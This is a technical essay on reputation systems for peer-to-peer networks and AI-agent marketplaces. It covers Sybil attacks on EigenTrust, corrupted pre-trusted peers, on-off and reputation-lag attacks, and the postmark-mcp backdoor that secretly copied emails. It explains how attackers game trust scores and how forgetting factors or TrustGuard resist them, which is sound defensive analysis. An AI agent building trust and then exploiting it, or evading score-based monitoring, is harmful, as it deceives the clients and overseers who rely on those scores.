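False identities can also raise the score of the attacker's main identity. In the earlier three-agent example, agent 1 is pre-trusted, *a* is 0.2 and all three agents have the same good record. Agent 3 now invents a fourth agent, and the two give all their trust to each other. Agents 1 and 2 don't change their ratings.

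| | Honest ratings | With one false identity |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (pre-trusted) | 0.429 | 0.238 |
| Agent 2 | 0.286 | 0.095 |
| Agent 3 | 0.286 | 0.370 |
| False identity | – | 0.296 |

Agent 3 moves from a tie for last place to first, ahead of the only pre-trusted agent. Agent 3 and the false identity it invented together hold two-thirds of all the trust. It did no extra work and did not trick any other agent into rating it more highly.

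This works because the random walker, once it reaches agent 3, steps to the false identity and comes straight back unless it jumps to agent 1 first. Traupman tested this with 100 attackers spread over ten simulated markets. A single false identity produced a measurable gain, and 50 more than doubled the attacker's score. In those markets the walker jumped with a probability of 0.15 at each step, so it completed a round trip without jumping with a probability of 0.85², or about 0.72. At that rate, false identities can multiply the attacker's score by at most about 3.6, however many the attacker creates.

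### Which scores can resist

Traupman summarises Cheng and Friedman's *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) as finding that every symmetric reputation system is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, so that swapping the peers' names would only swap their scores.

The theorem holds because an attacker can invent a duplicate of the whole network, with a false peer for every real one and the same ratings between them. A symmetric score cannot distinguish the most trusted real peer from its copy, so it must give both the same value, and the attacker then owns an identity that ties for first place. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric score can protect its rankings even from attackers that add just one identity.

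The theorem covers PageRank when the surfer can jump to any page with equal probability. Traupman applies it to EigenTrust too, arguing that everybody uses the same fixed list of pre-trusted peers. That seems doubtful, because the copies of the pre-trusted peers in a copied network would receive no grant of trust, and the whole copy would score zero. Pre-trusted peers therefore defeat the copying attack. EigenTrust is still vulnerable, as the table shows, because an attacker with some trust can use false identities to keep that trust circulating.

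To avoid the theorem, a score has to treat some peer differently from the rest, and the natural choice is the peer asking for the score. Maximum flow, one such method, treats each local trust value as the capacity of a pipe. The score A gives B is the most water that could flow from A to B. An attacker can add any number of pipes among its false identities, but all the water that reaches them must first pass through pipes that honest peers laid, so the false identities cannot raise its score.

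Loiseau notes that they also cannot be ruled out as a way of climbing the rankings. Suppose that A's pipe to an attacker has a capacity of 2, and that an honest peer, C, gets 1 unit directly from A and 2 more through the attacker. C leads the attacker 3 to 2. If the attacker withdraws its good rating of C, C drops to 1 and the attacker overtakes it.

Loiseau's slides list another method, PathRank, that resists both kinds of gain. PathRank scores a peer by the length of the shortest trust path to it from the asking peer, with stronger ratings counting as shorter steps. Any peer whose shortest path runs through the attacker already ranks below the attacker, so the attacker gains nothing by sabotaging it. False identities behind the attacker are even further from the asking peer, so they can't improve the attacker's rank.

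This immunity has drawbacks. PathRank looks only at the best path, so ten independent recommendations count for no more than the strongest one. Maximum flow uses them all, but Traupman notes that it is slow to compute and saw no evidence that a faster approximation would work for very large networks. Both methods also give each asker a different answer, so an agent has no single public score.

Theorists are still working out when reputation mechanisms can resist Sybil attacks. In 2011, Seuken and Parkes concluded that mechanisms with three particular properties cannot prevent "strongly beneficial" Sybil attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* proves that this result fails under a stricter definition of how much the attacker gains, and sets out requirements that make a mechanism resistant.

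### When a pre-trusted peer turns

EigenTrust stops most collusion by relying on pre-trusted peers, so an attacker gains most by corrupting one of them. Kamvar and colleagues warned that no pre-trusted peer should belong to a malicious group. They suggested choosing very few pre-trusted peers and left better ways of selecting them to future research.

The formula shows how much is at stake. Let *q* be the fraction of the grant that goes to corrupted pre-trusted peers. Suppose that they and their accomplices give trust only to each other, and that no honest peer trusts any of them. Their total score then satisfies

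*T* = (1 − *a*) *T* + *a* *q*

so *T* = *q*. If an attacker corrupts one of three equal pre-trusted peers, its group gets a third of all the trust in the network, whatever the value of *a*. If honest peers still trust the corrupted one because of its good record, the group gets more.

Choosing more pre-trusted peers spreads the risk but does not reduce the average loss. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. A network with one pre-trusted peer has a 5 per cent chance of losing the whole grant to an attacker. With ten, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one is compromised, but each compromised peer gives the attacker only a tenth of the grant. The expected loss is 5 per cent of the grant in both cases. Most operators would still prefer ten, since they could survive losing one.

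A pre-trusted peer that turns malicious is also unusually hard to demote. Its grant does not depend on ratings, so even if every peer in the network stopped trusting it, it would keep a score of *a* divided by the number of pre-trusted peers. With three pre-trusted peers and *a* at 0.2, that score is 0.067, which is seven times the average in a network of 105 peers like the one in the 2003 simulations. Somebody has to notice the problem and remove the peer from the list by hand.

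Traupman found that a pre-trusted attacker can also pass its advantage on to false identities. Those created by pre-trusted users scored nine times as high, on average, as those created by others, and creating them lowered the attacker's own score by only about 5 per cent. The attacker could then cheat through the false identities and discard them, keeping its main record clean. Traupman called the power of pre-trusted users an invitation for corruption.

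### Repairs

Traupman proposed two changes. The first, Relative Rank, compares each user's EigenTrust score with the best scores among users who have received the same number of ratings. Bad ratings count towards that number but add nothing to the EigenTrust score, so a user who collects them ranks lower. Ratings from false identities hurt an attacker in the same way, because each one raises the standard the attacker has to meet.

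Traupman tested this in a simulated market where 95 per cent of users behaved honestly 98 per cent of the time and the rest almost never did. Without screening, 86.6 per cent of transactions succeeded. When users refused partners with a low Relative Rank, the success rate rose to 95.6 per cent, close to the 96 per cent expected if only the honest users had traded. Ordinary users could no longer raise their Relative Rank with false identities, but pre-trusted users still could. Traupman had no proof that Relative Rank resists false identities created by ordinary users, and acknowledged that the result might come from the simulation's settings.

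The second change, an algorithm called RAW, forbids the random walker from visiting the same peer twice between jumps, so it can't go back and forth between an attacker and its false identity. An attacker can still lead the walker into dead ends, so that it spends less time with other peers, but Traupman proved that this can raise a score by at most about 2.6 times, and saw no practical gain from it in simulations. RAW also lets each user choose where the walks start, so there is no common list of pre-trusted peers to corrupt. However, the network has to simulate the walks directly, because the short repeated calculation that EigenTrust uses no longer works.

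Fan and colleagues examined another weakness, EigenTrust's assumption that peers that supply good files also give honest ratings. They first reproduced the 2003 results almost exactly, then made peers that supplied good files give false ratings some of the time, and EigenTrust's performance got steadily worse. When these peers rated falsely 40 per cent of the time and malicious peers made up 10 to 30 per cent of the network, EigenTrust let through more fakes than choosing at random. Peers that supply good files probably don't lie that often out of malice, but careless ratings would do the same damage.

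Their replacement, EigenTrust++, makes three changes. It measures local trust as the proportion of good outcomes, so a partner with 20 good files and no bad ones no longer ties with one that has sent 10,000 good files and 9,980 bad ones. It also gives more weight to raters who agree with the peer doing the asking. For two peers *u* and *v*, the similarity is

sim(*u*, *v*) = 1 − √(average of (*u*'s rating − *v*'s rating)²)

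taken over the partners they have both rated. If they agree exactly about one partner and differ by 0.6 about another, their similarity is about 0.58. Finally, trust passes from one peer to the next only if a mixture of similarity and local trust clears a threshold, with similarity making up 85 per cent of the mixture.

Fan and colleagues report that EigenTrust++ significantly outperformed EigenTrust against all four simulated attacks. The similarity test should work well against attackers that rate fake files highly and genuine files poorly. It has less data to compare when peers have few partners in common, and a careful spy could rate everybody honestly except its accomplices. An agent compromised mid-task would also initially keep the similarity scores earned by its honest ratings.

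Simulations can only show that a repair stops the attacks its designers thought of. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, compared the field to cryptography before it had proofs of security, when it was a patchwork of improvised techniques. He proposed a system with a provable guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions.

### The price of a new name

Kamvar and colleagues proposed countering Sybil attacks more directly by making identities harder to create. They suggested that newcomers solve a puzzle that a computer cannot, now known as a CAPTCHA, and gave the example of Yahoo, which made people read text from an image before opening an email account.

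CAPTCHAs cannot protect a marketplace of AI agents in this way, because the legitimate members are also programs and the test would exclude them.

The remaining option is to charge an entry fee. Loiseau notes that this can prevent whitewashing if the fee costs more than a cheat gains by starting again. Traupman doubted whether fees high enough to stop abuse would be low enough for honest users. If a newcomer could steal 50 on its first job, the fee would have to be at least 50, and an honest newcomer earning 5 a job would need ten jobs to recover it. A market can ease the problem by giving newcomers only small jobs. An entry fee does not stop an attacker that takes over an existing agent, because the owner has already paid it.

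## Why an earned score falls slowly

The three agents in the earlier example had 50 good outcomes with each partner, which gave agents 2 and 3 equal scores of 0.286. If agent 3 is then compromised and every later job it does for the other two fails, its score falls so slowly at first that anyone relying on the score would see little reason for alarm.

### Fifty failures to cancel fifty successes

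After *k* failures with each partner, agents 1 and 2 both have a local trust value of 50 − *k* for agent 3. They still have a value of 50 for each other. Each therefore gives agent 3 this share of its trust:

*q* = (50 − *k*) / (100 − *k*)

Agent 3 receives trust only from these two agents, whose scores add up to 1 − *t*₃. Its own score is therefore

*t*₃ = 0.8 *q* (1 − *t*₃)

which gives *t*₃ = 0.8*q* / (1 + 0.8*q*).

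| Failures with each partner | Share *q* | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 10 | 0.444 | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.262 |
| 25 | 0.333 | 0.460 | 0.330 | 0.211 |
| 40 | 0.167 | 0.501 | 0.381 | 0.118 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0 |

Ten straight failures with each partner lower agent 3's score by only 8 per cent, and halving the score takes 37. If agent 1 chooses partners in proportion to their scores, as Kamvar and colleagues recommended, it initially picks agent 3 over agent 2 half the time. That share falls only to 47 per cent after 10 failures and to 39 per cent after 25.

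The calculation weakens the effect of each failure. After ten failures, agent 3's local trust value has fallen by a fifth, from 50 to 40. Its share has fallen by only a ninth, because EigenTrust divides that value by a total that has also fallen by ten. Its score has fallen by even less, because the trust it loses goes to agents 1 and 2, which pass some of it back.

Each failure cancels one success, so a score built on *n* good outcomes and no bad ones reaches zero only after *n* failures. A longer record also makes the score fall more slowly. If each agent had started with 500 good outcomes with each partner, ten failures would lower agent 3's score only from 0.286 to 0.284.

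Agents 1 and 2 could check their own records and stop hiring agent 3 after a failure or two. But the score is mainly for agents that have no such records, and they would still see 0.262 after ten failures.

### A newcomer with borrowed trust

Agent 3 can also do harm through its ratings, before anyone has recorded a single failure. Suppose that a newcomer, agent 4, joins and trusts nobody. Agent 3 reports a good outcome with agent 4 and withdraws its ratings of agents 1 and 2, so all its trust goes to the newcomer. Since agent 4 has rated nobody, EigenTrust passes its trust to agent 1, the only pre-trusted peer. The scores now satisfy

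*t*₁ = 0.8 × (*t*₂/2 + *t*₄) + 0.2

*t*₂ = 0.8 × *t*₁/2

*t*₃ = 0.8 × (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2

*t*₄ = 0.8 × *t*₃

The last three equations give *t*₂ = 0.4*t*₁, *t*₃ = 0.56*t*₁ and *t*₄ = 0.448*t*₁. The four scores add up to 1, so *t*₁ = 1/2.408, or 0.415. Agent 2 scores 0.166, agent 3 scores 0.233 and the newcomer scores 0.186.

The newcomer, which has done no work, immediately ranks above agent 2, which has 100 good outcomes and no bad ones. Agent 2 has lost more than 40 per cent of its score because agent 3 stopped vouching for it, while agent 3 has lost less than a fifth of its own.

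Bad work by the newcomer cannot lower its score. Agents 1 and 2 already give it a share of zero, and EigenTrust treats a negative record as zero. The newcomer's score is always 80 per cent of agent 3's, so it falls only if agent 3's does. If agent 3 keeps doing good work, as the spies did in the 2003 simulations, the newcomer can fail indefinitely and keep its score of 0.186. If agent 3 also starts to fail, the newcomer's score is still 0.144 after agent 3 has failed 25 times with each partner.

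### Where the delay comes from

The score in the table falls slowly mainly because the counts are cumulative, so old outcomes weigh as much as new ones. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009) warn in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* that in any system that relies only on long-term history, an attacker can misbehave for a short time at little risk, because its past behavior heavily outweighs its current behavior. Agents that build a good record and then attack are known as "traitors".

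Some designers have deliberately made scores slow to change. CORE, a reputation system for wireless networks of mobile devices, gives older observations more weight than recent ones so that an occasional lapse hardly affects a device's standing. Slow scores also offer some protection against slander. Hoffman and colleagues note that a group of liars can quickly ruin an honest agent if scores react strongly to bad reports, but a bad agent can misbehave for longer if they react weakly. Giving recent outcomes more weight would make scores fall faster, but it would also make false accusations more effective.

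Recalculating scores only at intervals, such as the 50 rounds of queries in the 2003 simulations, adds further delay. Suppose agent 3 turns just after a recalculation and does one job per round for each partner. Its published score would stay at 0.286 through all 50 failures with each partner, then drop to zero. More frequent recalculation would remove this delay, but the score would still decline slowly, as in the table.

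Reports of failures can also arrive late or never. A buyer who pays in advance may wait two weeks before realising the goods are not coming, and the seller can cheat others in the meantime. If an agent does its job properly but also sends the client's data to an attacker, the client will probably record a good outcome, and the agent's score will rise.

Finally, a compromised agent's ratings keep their weight for as long as its score stays high. It can use them to promote accomplices and to lower the scores of agents that might complain about it. Hoffman and colleagues describe attackers that slander their critics, because many systems give less weight to reports from agents with poor reputations. In the four-agent example, agent 3 did something similar just by withdrawing its trust. Agent 2's score fell from 0.286 to 0.166, so its complaints about agent 3 would also count for less.

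Even if these delays are short, an agent can do serious harm within one task. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which several LLM agents answer the same question, discuss their answers and combine them in a vote weighted by reputation. In one example, ten agents have to find the centre of a circle. Seven give the correct answer, (3, −1), while three attackers with high reputations give (3, 1). If each honest agent has a weight of 1, the attackers win the vote if each has a weight above 2⅓. They may lose weight in the next debate, but their wrong answer has already decided this one. A score that changes only between tasks cannot protect the task in which an agent turns malicious, however severe the penalty.

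### How attackers use the delay

In an on-off attack, an agent earns a reputation by behaving well and then misbehaves. Zhang and colleagues tested a version in which the attackers never return to good behaviour, but other attackers alternate between the two. In the three-agent example, agent 3 could fail 25 times with each partner, then do 25 good jobs for each and start again. Half its work would be bad, yet its local trust values would never fall below 25. Its share would shrink over the cycles only because agents 1 and 2 kept adding good outcomes with each other.

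Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that, for four kinds of trust model, an attacker can always find a cycle of good behavior and cheating that exploits the model indefinitely. No single cycle works forever against a fifth model, AER. Groups can also alternate, in what Hoffman and colleagues call an oscillation attack. One team cheats while another behaves well and slows the decline of the cheats' reputations, and the teams later swap roles.

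*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested several other strategies in a simulated market. In one, the value imbalance attack, a seller is honest in small sales and cheats in large ones. EigenTrust has no defence against this because it counts every download equally. An agent that does 50 jobs worth 1 each and then steals 1,000 on the next still has a local trust value of 49.

In the reputation lag attack, a seller exploits the time before buyers learn that it has cheated them. The seller was honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened a new account. A re-entry attack is whitewashing by a seller that is never honest under any of its names.

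The market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used the strategy under test. Buyers learned the outcome of each sale after 14 days and always reported it truthfully. Honest sellers kept 25 per cent of the price as profit, while cheats shipped nothing and kept the full price.

Kerr and Cohen ran the attacks against five trust systems, which did not include EigenTrust. In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers learn only from their own purchases. The Beta Reputation System estimates each seller's honesty from all buyers' counts of good and bad sales. TRAVOS is similar but relies on a buyer's own experience once there is enough. In Yu and Singh's system, a buyer without enough experience of its own asks a chain of neighbours. In Basic Trunits, which Kerr and Cohen designed, a seller stakes units of trust on each sale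 and loses them if it cheats. The table gives the average cheat's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, so a figure above 100 means cheating was more profitable than honesty.

| System | Random cheating | Value imbalance | Reputation lag | Re-entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 146 | 139 | 5,573 |
| Beta | 63 | 126 | 59 | 229 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 225 | 74 | 310 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 200 | 270 | 263 |
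| Basic Trunits | 0 | 35 | 101 | 292 |

Four of the five systems made random cheating less profitable than honesty, the test designers usually ran, but each of the four failed against at least two of the planned attacks. Basic Trunits resisted value imbalance because a large sale required a large stake. TRAVOS did especially badly against value imbalance, apparently because buyers with enough experience of a seller stopped listening to other buyers. When the seller changed its behaviour, each buyer had to find out separately.

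The lag attack failed against Beta and TRAVOS because, after the first wave of cheating, buyers had found reliable sellers and preferred them to the cheats' new accounts. The re-entry attackers avoided this by offering every product from the start, including those they could not supply, which made honest sellers harder to find. Against Beta they sold 57 per cent as much as honest sellers, but they earned more than twice the profit because they shipped nothing.

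These figures come from a market that favoured cheats, because new accounts were free and sellers could accept unlimited orders. But Kerr and Cohen also chose the timing of the attacks arbitrarily and did not try to improve it. Cheats who ran the three planned attacks at once through separate accounts earned at least 2.9 times as much as honest sellers under every system, and they did not need to know which system was in use.

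### Good deeds first, then a pause

Sirur and Muller argue in *The Reputation Lag Attack* that Kerr and Cohen underestimated lag. Kerr and Cohen's re-entry attackers exploited the same 14-day delay, so Sirur and Muller consider re-entry a lag attack without the honest phase. Kerr and Cohen also had all buyers learn of a bad sale at the same moment, whereas in many networks news spreads gradually from one user to another. Sirur and Muller therefore define a reputation lag attack more broadly, as any case in which a user accepts an interaction it would have refused if it had known everything already known elsewhere in the network.

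They then proved that if old and new behaviour count equally, an attacker can do no better than perform all its good deeds first, wait for the news to spread, and then cheat as much as possible. Swapping a bad act with a good one that comes right after it gives the good news longer to spread and the bad news less time, so no user trusts the attacker less than before. Repeating these swaps turns any plan into the good-wait-bad order. The proof does not hold if reputation decays with time, because the good deeds would lose value during the wait.

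*Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies* (Sirur and Muller, 2022) measured how much the order matters in a simulated network of 400 users. Users refused to deal with the attacker once they knew of at least five more cheats than good deals. If news spread instantly, an attacker with 64 good deals could cheat 69 times in total before everyone refused to deal with it. If every user knew about all the good deals but only about their own losses, the attacker could cheat each of them 69 times, or 27,600 times in total.

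Fast attackers that waited long enough came close to that maximum. The wait was short, since news of a good deal took on average less time to reach all 400 users than two connected users typically went between conversations. When attackers mixed the 64 good deals at random among their cheats, they gained only about 64 extra cheats, so *n* good outcomes again allowed about *n* bad ones. Attackers that did the good deals first and paused before cheating could cheat each victim *n* times.

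The attacker's speed mattered most. Successful cheats rose steeply around the point where the attacker acted as often as all the users combined exchanged news. Sirur and Muller accept that an attacker may be unable to act 100,000 times as fast as everyone else where communication is quick, but think it could where news takes hours, days or weeks to spread. A software agent that works around the clock for clients who check the results once a week might well be fast enough. Operators can limit the damage by speeding up reports or capping how many jobs an agent may take in a given time.

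Sirur and Muller proved that deciding whether an attacker can achieve a given number of cheats is NP-hard, so no known method can quickly find the best attack in every case. This does little to protect defenders, because the simple three-stage plan came close to the maximum number of cheats in the simulations.

An attacker that takes over an established agent can go straight to the last stage, because the owner has already done the good work and news of it has spread. Like a seller about to leave the market, the attacker has no further use for the reputation. Kerr and Cohen call this the exit problem and describe it as extremely difficult to combat.

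### The postmark-mcp package

A software package for AI agents followed the same pattern in September 2025. The package, postmark-mcp, used the Model Context Protocol to let agents send email through Postmark, a service that delivers email for other companies' applications. Someone unconnected with Postmark published it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Postmark said the impostor "built trust over 15 versions" and then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16.

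The backdoor was a single line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Koi, the security firm that discovered it, said the emails at risk included password resets, invoices and internal memos. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* and The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* both date the malicious update to 17 September. OSV, a public database of security flaws in open-source software, listed the package nine days later in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

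The scale of the harm is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package, assuming that a fifth of those downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT put total downloads before removal at more than 1,643. If both figures are right, most of the downloads came within about a week, so the package may not have had a long history of good service. It is also unknown whether the developer, who did not answer Koi's questions, planned the theft from the start, which would make the package a sleeper, or decided on it later.

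A score based on completed jobs would probably have missed the package's change to stealing emails. The emails still reached their recipients, so an agent using the package would have recorded each delivery as a success. The package's local trust value in EigenTrust would have kept rising during the theft. Koi instead caught it when its monitoring software flagged a suspicious change in behaviour between versions.

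The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but Koi warned that copies already installed would keep forwarding email until their users removed them. A lower score would have had the same limitation, since it could have discouraged new users but would not have stopped the copies already running.

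## Bayesian trust scores that forget

The Beta trust score estimates the chance that an agent's next job will go well. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed it a year before EigenTrust appeared, and Zhang and colleagues still used it as a baseline for LLM agents in 2026. After a long good record, the plain score falls as slowly as a local trust value does. It falls faster if old outcomes lose weight over time and failures count for more than successes, but both changes also disadvantage honest agents.

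### From counts to a probability

Suppose that an agent does each job well with a fixed probability *p*, which its clients do not know. A client with no experience of the agent might treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This starting assumption is called the prior. A good outcome multiplies the plausibility of each value by *p*, which favours high values, and a bad outcome multiplies it by 1 − *p*. After *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, the plausibility of *p* is proportional to

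*p*ʳ (1 − *p*)ˢ

Statisticians call this curve a Beta distribution, with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1. The Beta trust score is its mean:

score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

An agent with no recorded outcomes scores 0.5, as if it already had one good outcome and one bad one. An agent with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8.

Like local trust in EigenTrust++, the score is based on a proportion, so 20 good outcomes and no bad ones give 0.95, while 10,000 good and 9,980 bad give 0.50.

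The spread of the curve shows how much evidence is behind the score. An agent with 79 good outcomes and 19 bad ones also scores 0.8, but its curve has a standard deviation of 0.04, against 0.12 for the agent with eight outcomes. *TRAVOS*, a trust model for software agents (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), turns the spread into a confidence figure, the probability that *p* lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is about 58 per cent for the shorter record and 99 per cent for the longer one. An agent using TRAVOS asks other agents only if this figure is too low.

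High confidence is no protection against a turn, because the calculation assumes that *p* never changes.

Jøsang and Ismail also allow ratings to be partly good and partly bad, and to carry more weight for larger deals. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. Weighting by value makes small sales less useful as preparation for a large fraud. With weighting, the agent from the previous section that did 50 jobs worth 1 each and then stole 1,000 would see its score drop from 0.98 to 0.05 after the theft. The drop comes too late for the victim, but a careful client could have seen beforehand that the 0.98 was based on only 50 units of business.

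With equal weights, the plain score reacts slowly to failures. After 100 good outcomes followed by *k* failures, it is 101/(102 + *k*), so it falls below 0.5 only after 101 failures in a row.

### Letting old outcomes fade

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the client multiplies both counts by γ:

after a good outcome: *r* ← γ*r* + 1, *s* ← γ*s*

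after a bad outcome: *r* ← γ*r*, *s* ← γ*s* + 1

With γ at 0.9, the latest outcome has a weight of 1, the one before it has 0.9, and the one ten jobs before the latest has 0.35. The client only has to store the two running counts, not the whole history.

Fading limits how much credit an agent can build up. If every job goes well, *r* climbs towards a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. If an agent at that ceiling starts failing, each failure shrinks both counts by a tenth and then adds 1 to *s*. After six failures, *r* is 5.3 and *s* is 4.7. After seven, they are 4.8 and 5.2, and the score is below 0.5.

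Jøsang and Ismail illustrate the effect of forgetting with an agent that receives 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the agent ends with a score of 0.5, the same as an agent with no ratings. With the forgetting factor γ at 0.9, their formula gives a score that falls below 0.5 at the seventh bad rating and ends at 0.14.

The drawback is that the score never reflects more than about ten outcomes' worth of evidence. For an agent that succeeds nine times in ten, the standard deviation stays around 0.1, however long the agent works. Jøsang and Ismail do not fade the prior, which caps the score. A perfect agent cannot score above 0.92 when γ is 0.9, or above 0.67 when γ is 0 and only the last outcome counts. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* drops the separate prior and uses *r*/(*r* + *s*), so a perfect agent can score 1. Dropping the prior does not affect when a score crosses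 0.5, because the prior adds the same amount to both counts.

### Counting failures more heavily

With a failure penalty ω, each bad outcome adds ω to *s* instead of 1. If γ is 0.9 and ω is 3, an agent with a long clean record has a score below 0.5 after three consecutive failures. The table gives the number of consecutive failures needed for other settings. The first row assumes 100 good outcomes, and the others assume a record long enough for *r* to reach its limit.

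| Forgetting factor γ | Limit on *r* | Failures needed, ω = 1 | Failures needed, ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | none | 101 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Without forgetting, a penalty only divides the number of tolerated failures by ω. With ω = 3, an agent with 100 good outcomes falls below 0.5 on its 34th failure, and one with 1,000 on its 334th. An agent with a longer record can therefore still fail more often, and an attacker can offset the penalty by choosing a victim with three times the history. With forgetting, a longer record stops helping once *r* is near its limit.

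The penalty also lowers the scores of honest agents. Suppose that an agent's reliability, the share of jobs it does well, is ρ. On average, each job adds ρ to *r* and ω(1 − ρ) to *s*, while fading removes a fraction 1 − γ of each count. The counts level off when the additions equal the losses, at

*r* = ρ/(1 − γ) and *s* = ω(1 − ρ)/(1 − γ)

Dividing *r* by the sum of the two cancels 1 − γ and gives the steady state:

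score = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

The trust score of an agent with a reliability of 0.9 settles at 0.9 if ω is 1, but at 0.75 if ω is 3. The forgetting factor affects only how quickly the score settles. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* derives this formula and reports that a simulation agreed with it to within 0.007. The gap between reliability and score varies with the agent's reliability. At ω = 3, a reliability of 0.99 gives a score of 0.97, while a reliability of 0.3 gives about 0.13.

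Bad luck alone can quickly lower a score of 0.75. With γ at 0.9 and ω at 3, one failure reduces it to 0.59, and a second in a row reduces it to 0.47. An honest agent that fails one job in ten at random will have two failures in a row about once every 110 jobs. A client that dismissed every agent below 0.5 would eventually dismiss nearly all agents of this quality.

A client that only compares the score with a fixed threshold does not need the penalty. If the score leaves out the prior, a record scores below 0.5 with ω at 3 exactly when it would score below 0.75 with ω at 1. The client could therefore drop the penalty, raise its threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, and make the same decisions. The penalty matters when the score is used in a further calculation, for example when a client picks partners with probability proportional to their scores.

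### Waiting and alternating

Forgetting helps agents that have stopped cheating, but also those that want to cheat again. Some designs apply γ at regular times rather than after each outcome, so an agent can clear its record by doing nothing. Suppose an agent has ten recent failures and no successes, which gives it a score of 0.08 with the prior included, and its counts shrink by a tenth each day. After 30 idle days, it scores 0.41, not far below a stranger's score. Without the prior, its score stays at zero while it is idle because both counts shrink in proportion, but one good job then raises it to about 0.7.

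Jøsang and Ismail apply γ after each rating, so an agent's score recovers through good jobs but not through waiting. With γ at 0.9 and ω at 3, 14 good jobs in a row bring the score back above 0.5, whether the agent has failed 20 times or 20,000.

An attacker can also avoid falling below the threshold. If it repeatedly does four good jobs and then cheats on the fifth, its score drops after each cheat but never below 0.507. The honest agent in the earlier example fails half as often, but its failures sometimes come together, so a client with a threshold of 0.5 would dismiss the honest agent and keep the attacker. A smaller γ makes this worse for honest agents, because it gives clusters of recent failures more weight.

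Letting γ depend on the score can make recovery harder. Sun, Han and colleagues (2006), in *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, studied attacks on trust scores in ad hoc networks, where wireless devices relay each other's messages without fixed equipment. In their adaptive forgetting scheme, a good record fades faster than a bad one. In their simulations, the full trust system, which includes several other defences, improved the network's throughput and detected malicious devices.

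Suppose γ is 0.8 while the score is at least 0.5 and 0.98 when it is lower, with no extra penalty for failures. An agent with a long clean record falls below 0.5 after four failures, as it would with γ fixed at 0.8. If it fails another 20 times, it needs 15 good jobs to get back above 0.5, instead of the four it would need with the fixed γ. But an agent that cheats on every third job never falls below 0.59, so the slower fading never applies to it. Adaptive forgetting therefore penalises a long spell of bad behaviour more than a careful mixture of good and bad. Other models drop the assumption of steady fading and estimate when an agent's behaviour changed.

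### TrustGuard

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, designed a score specifically for agents that alternate between building a reputation and exploiting it. They divide time into intervals and calculate three quantities. *R* is the average rating in the current interval, *H* summarises the ratings in earlier intervals, and *R* − *H* measures the recent change. The score is a weighted sum:

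score = *w*₁*R* + *w*₂*H* + *w*₃(*R* − *H*)

The weight *w*₃ is larger when behaviour is getting worse than when it is improving. Thermostats and other controllers use the same three terms: the present error, the accumulated error and the rate of change.

One experiment gave current behavior (*R*) a weight *w*₁ of 0.2 and history (*H*) a weight *w*₂ of 0.8. The weight on the change between them, *w*₃, was 0.2 for a decline and 0.05 for an improvement. If an agent with a perfect history suddenly does everything badly, *R* is 0 and *H* is 1, so its score falls from 1 to 0.6 in one interval. If an agent that has always failed suddenly does everything well, its score rises only from 0 to 0.25. Srivatsa and colleagues suggest giving a decline more weight than history, but in this experiment a decline had only a quarter of the weight of history.

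The history can also be averaged in more or less forgiving ways. One is to give older intervals less weight. Another is to weight each interval by the inverse of its rating, so that bad intervals count most. If an agent is rated 0.9 in four intervals and 0.1 in a fifth, an ordinary average gives 0.74, while the inverse weighting gives 0.35. In simulations, the inverse weighting made high scores harder to gain quickly and easier to lose.

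To compare settings, Srivatsa and colleagues measured the net good behaviour an attacker had to contribute for its reputation. They took the amount by which its behaviour exceeded its score while it was building trust, subtracted the amount by which it fell short while exploiting trust, and averaged the result over time. In a simulated network of about 1,024 nodes, attackers switched between good and bad behaviour every ten time units. With a history of five intervals, the net contribution was 63 per cent of that with ten. With 15, it was about three times that with ten. In a system without TrustGuard's adjustments, it was almost zero.

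A short history fails here because the attacker behaves well for longer than the history covers, so the record no longer includes its last bad spell. An attacker that knows the length of the history can time its cycle to match. Srivatsa and colleagues found that regular switching also took the attacker the least effort of four strategies. Switching at random intervals took 2.28 times as much effort, moving between random levels of good behaviour took 2.08 times as much, and drifting gradually between good and bad took 1.36 times as much.

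Longer histories take more storage, so TrustGuard compresses the older part. It stores the latest interval separately, averages the two before that into one value, the four before those into another, and so on. Eight stored values cover about 256 intervals. This worked well against attackers that switched between good and bad behaviour every 100 time units. With a plain history of ten intervals, such an attacker could restore its score after 100 units of bad behaviour by behaving well for ten. The compressed history kept the score down for longer, although an attacker could still restore it by behaving well for 256 intervals.

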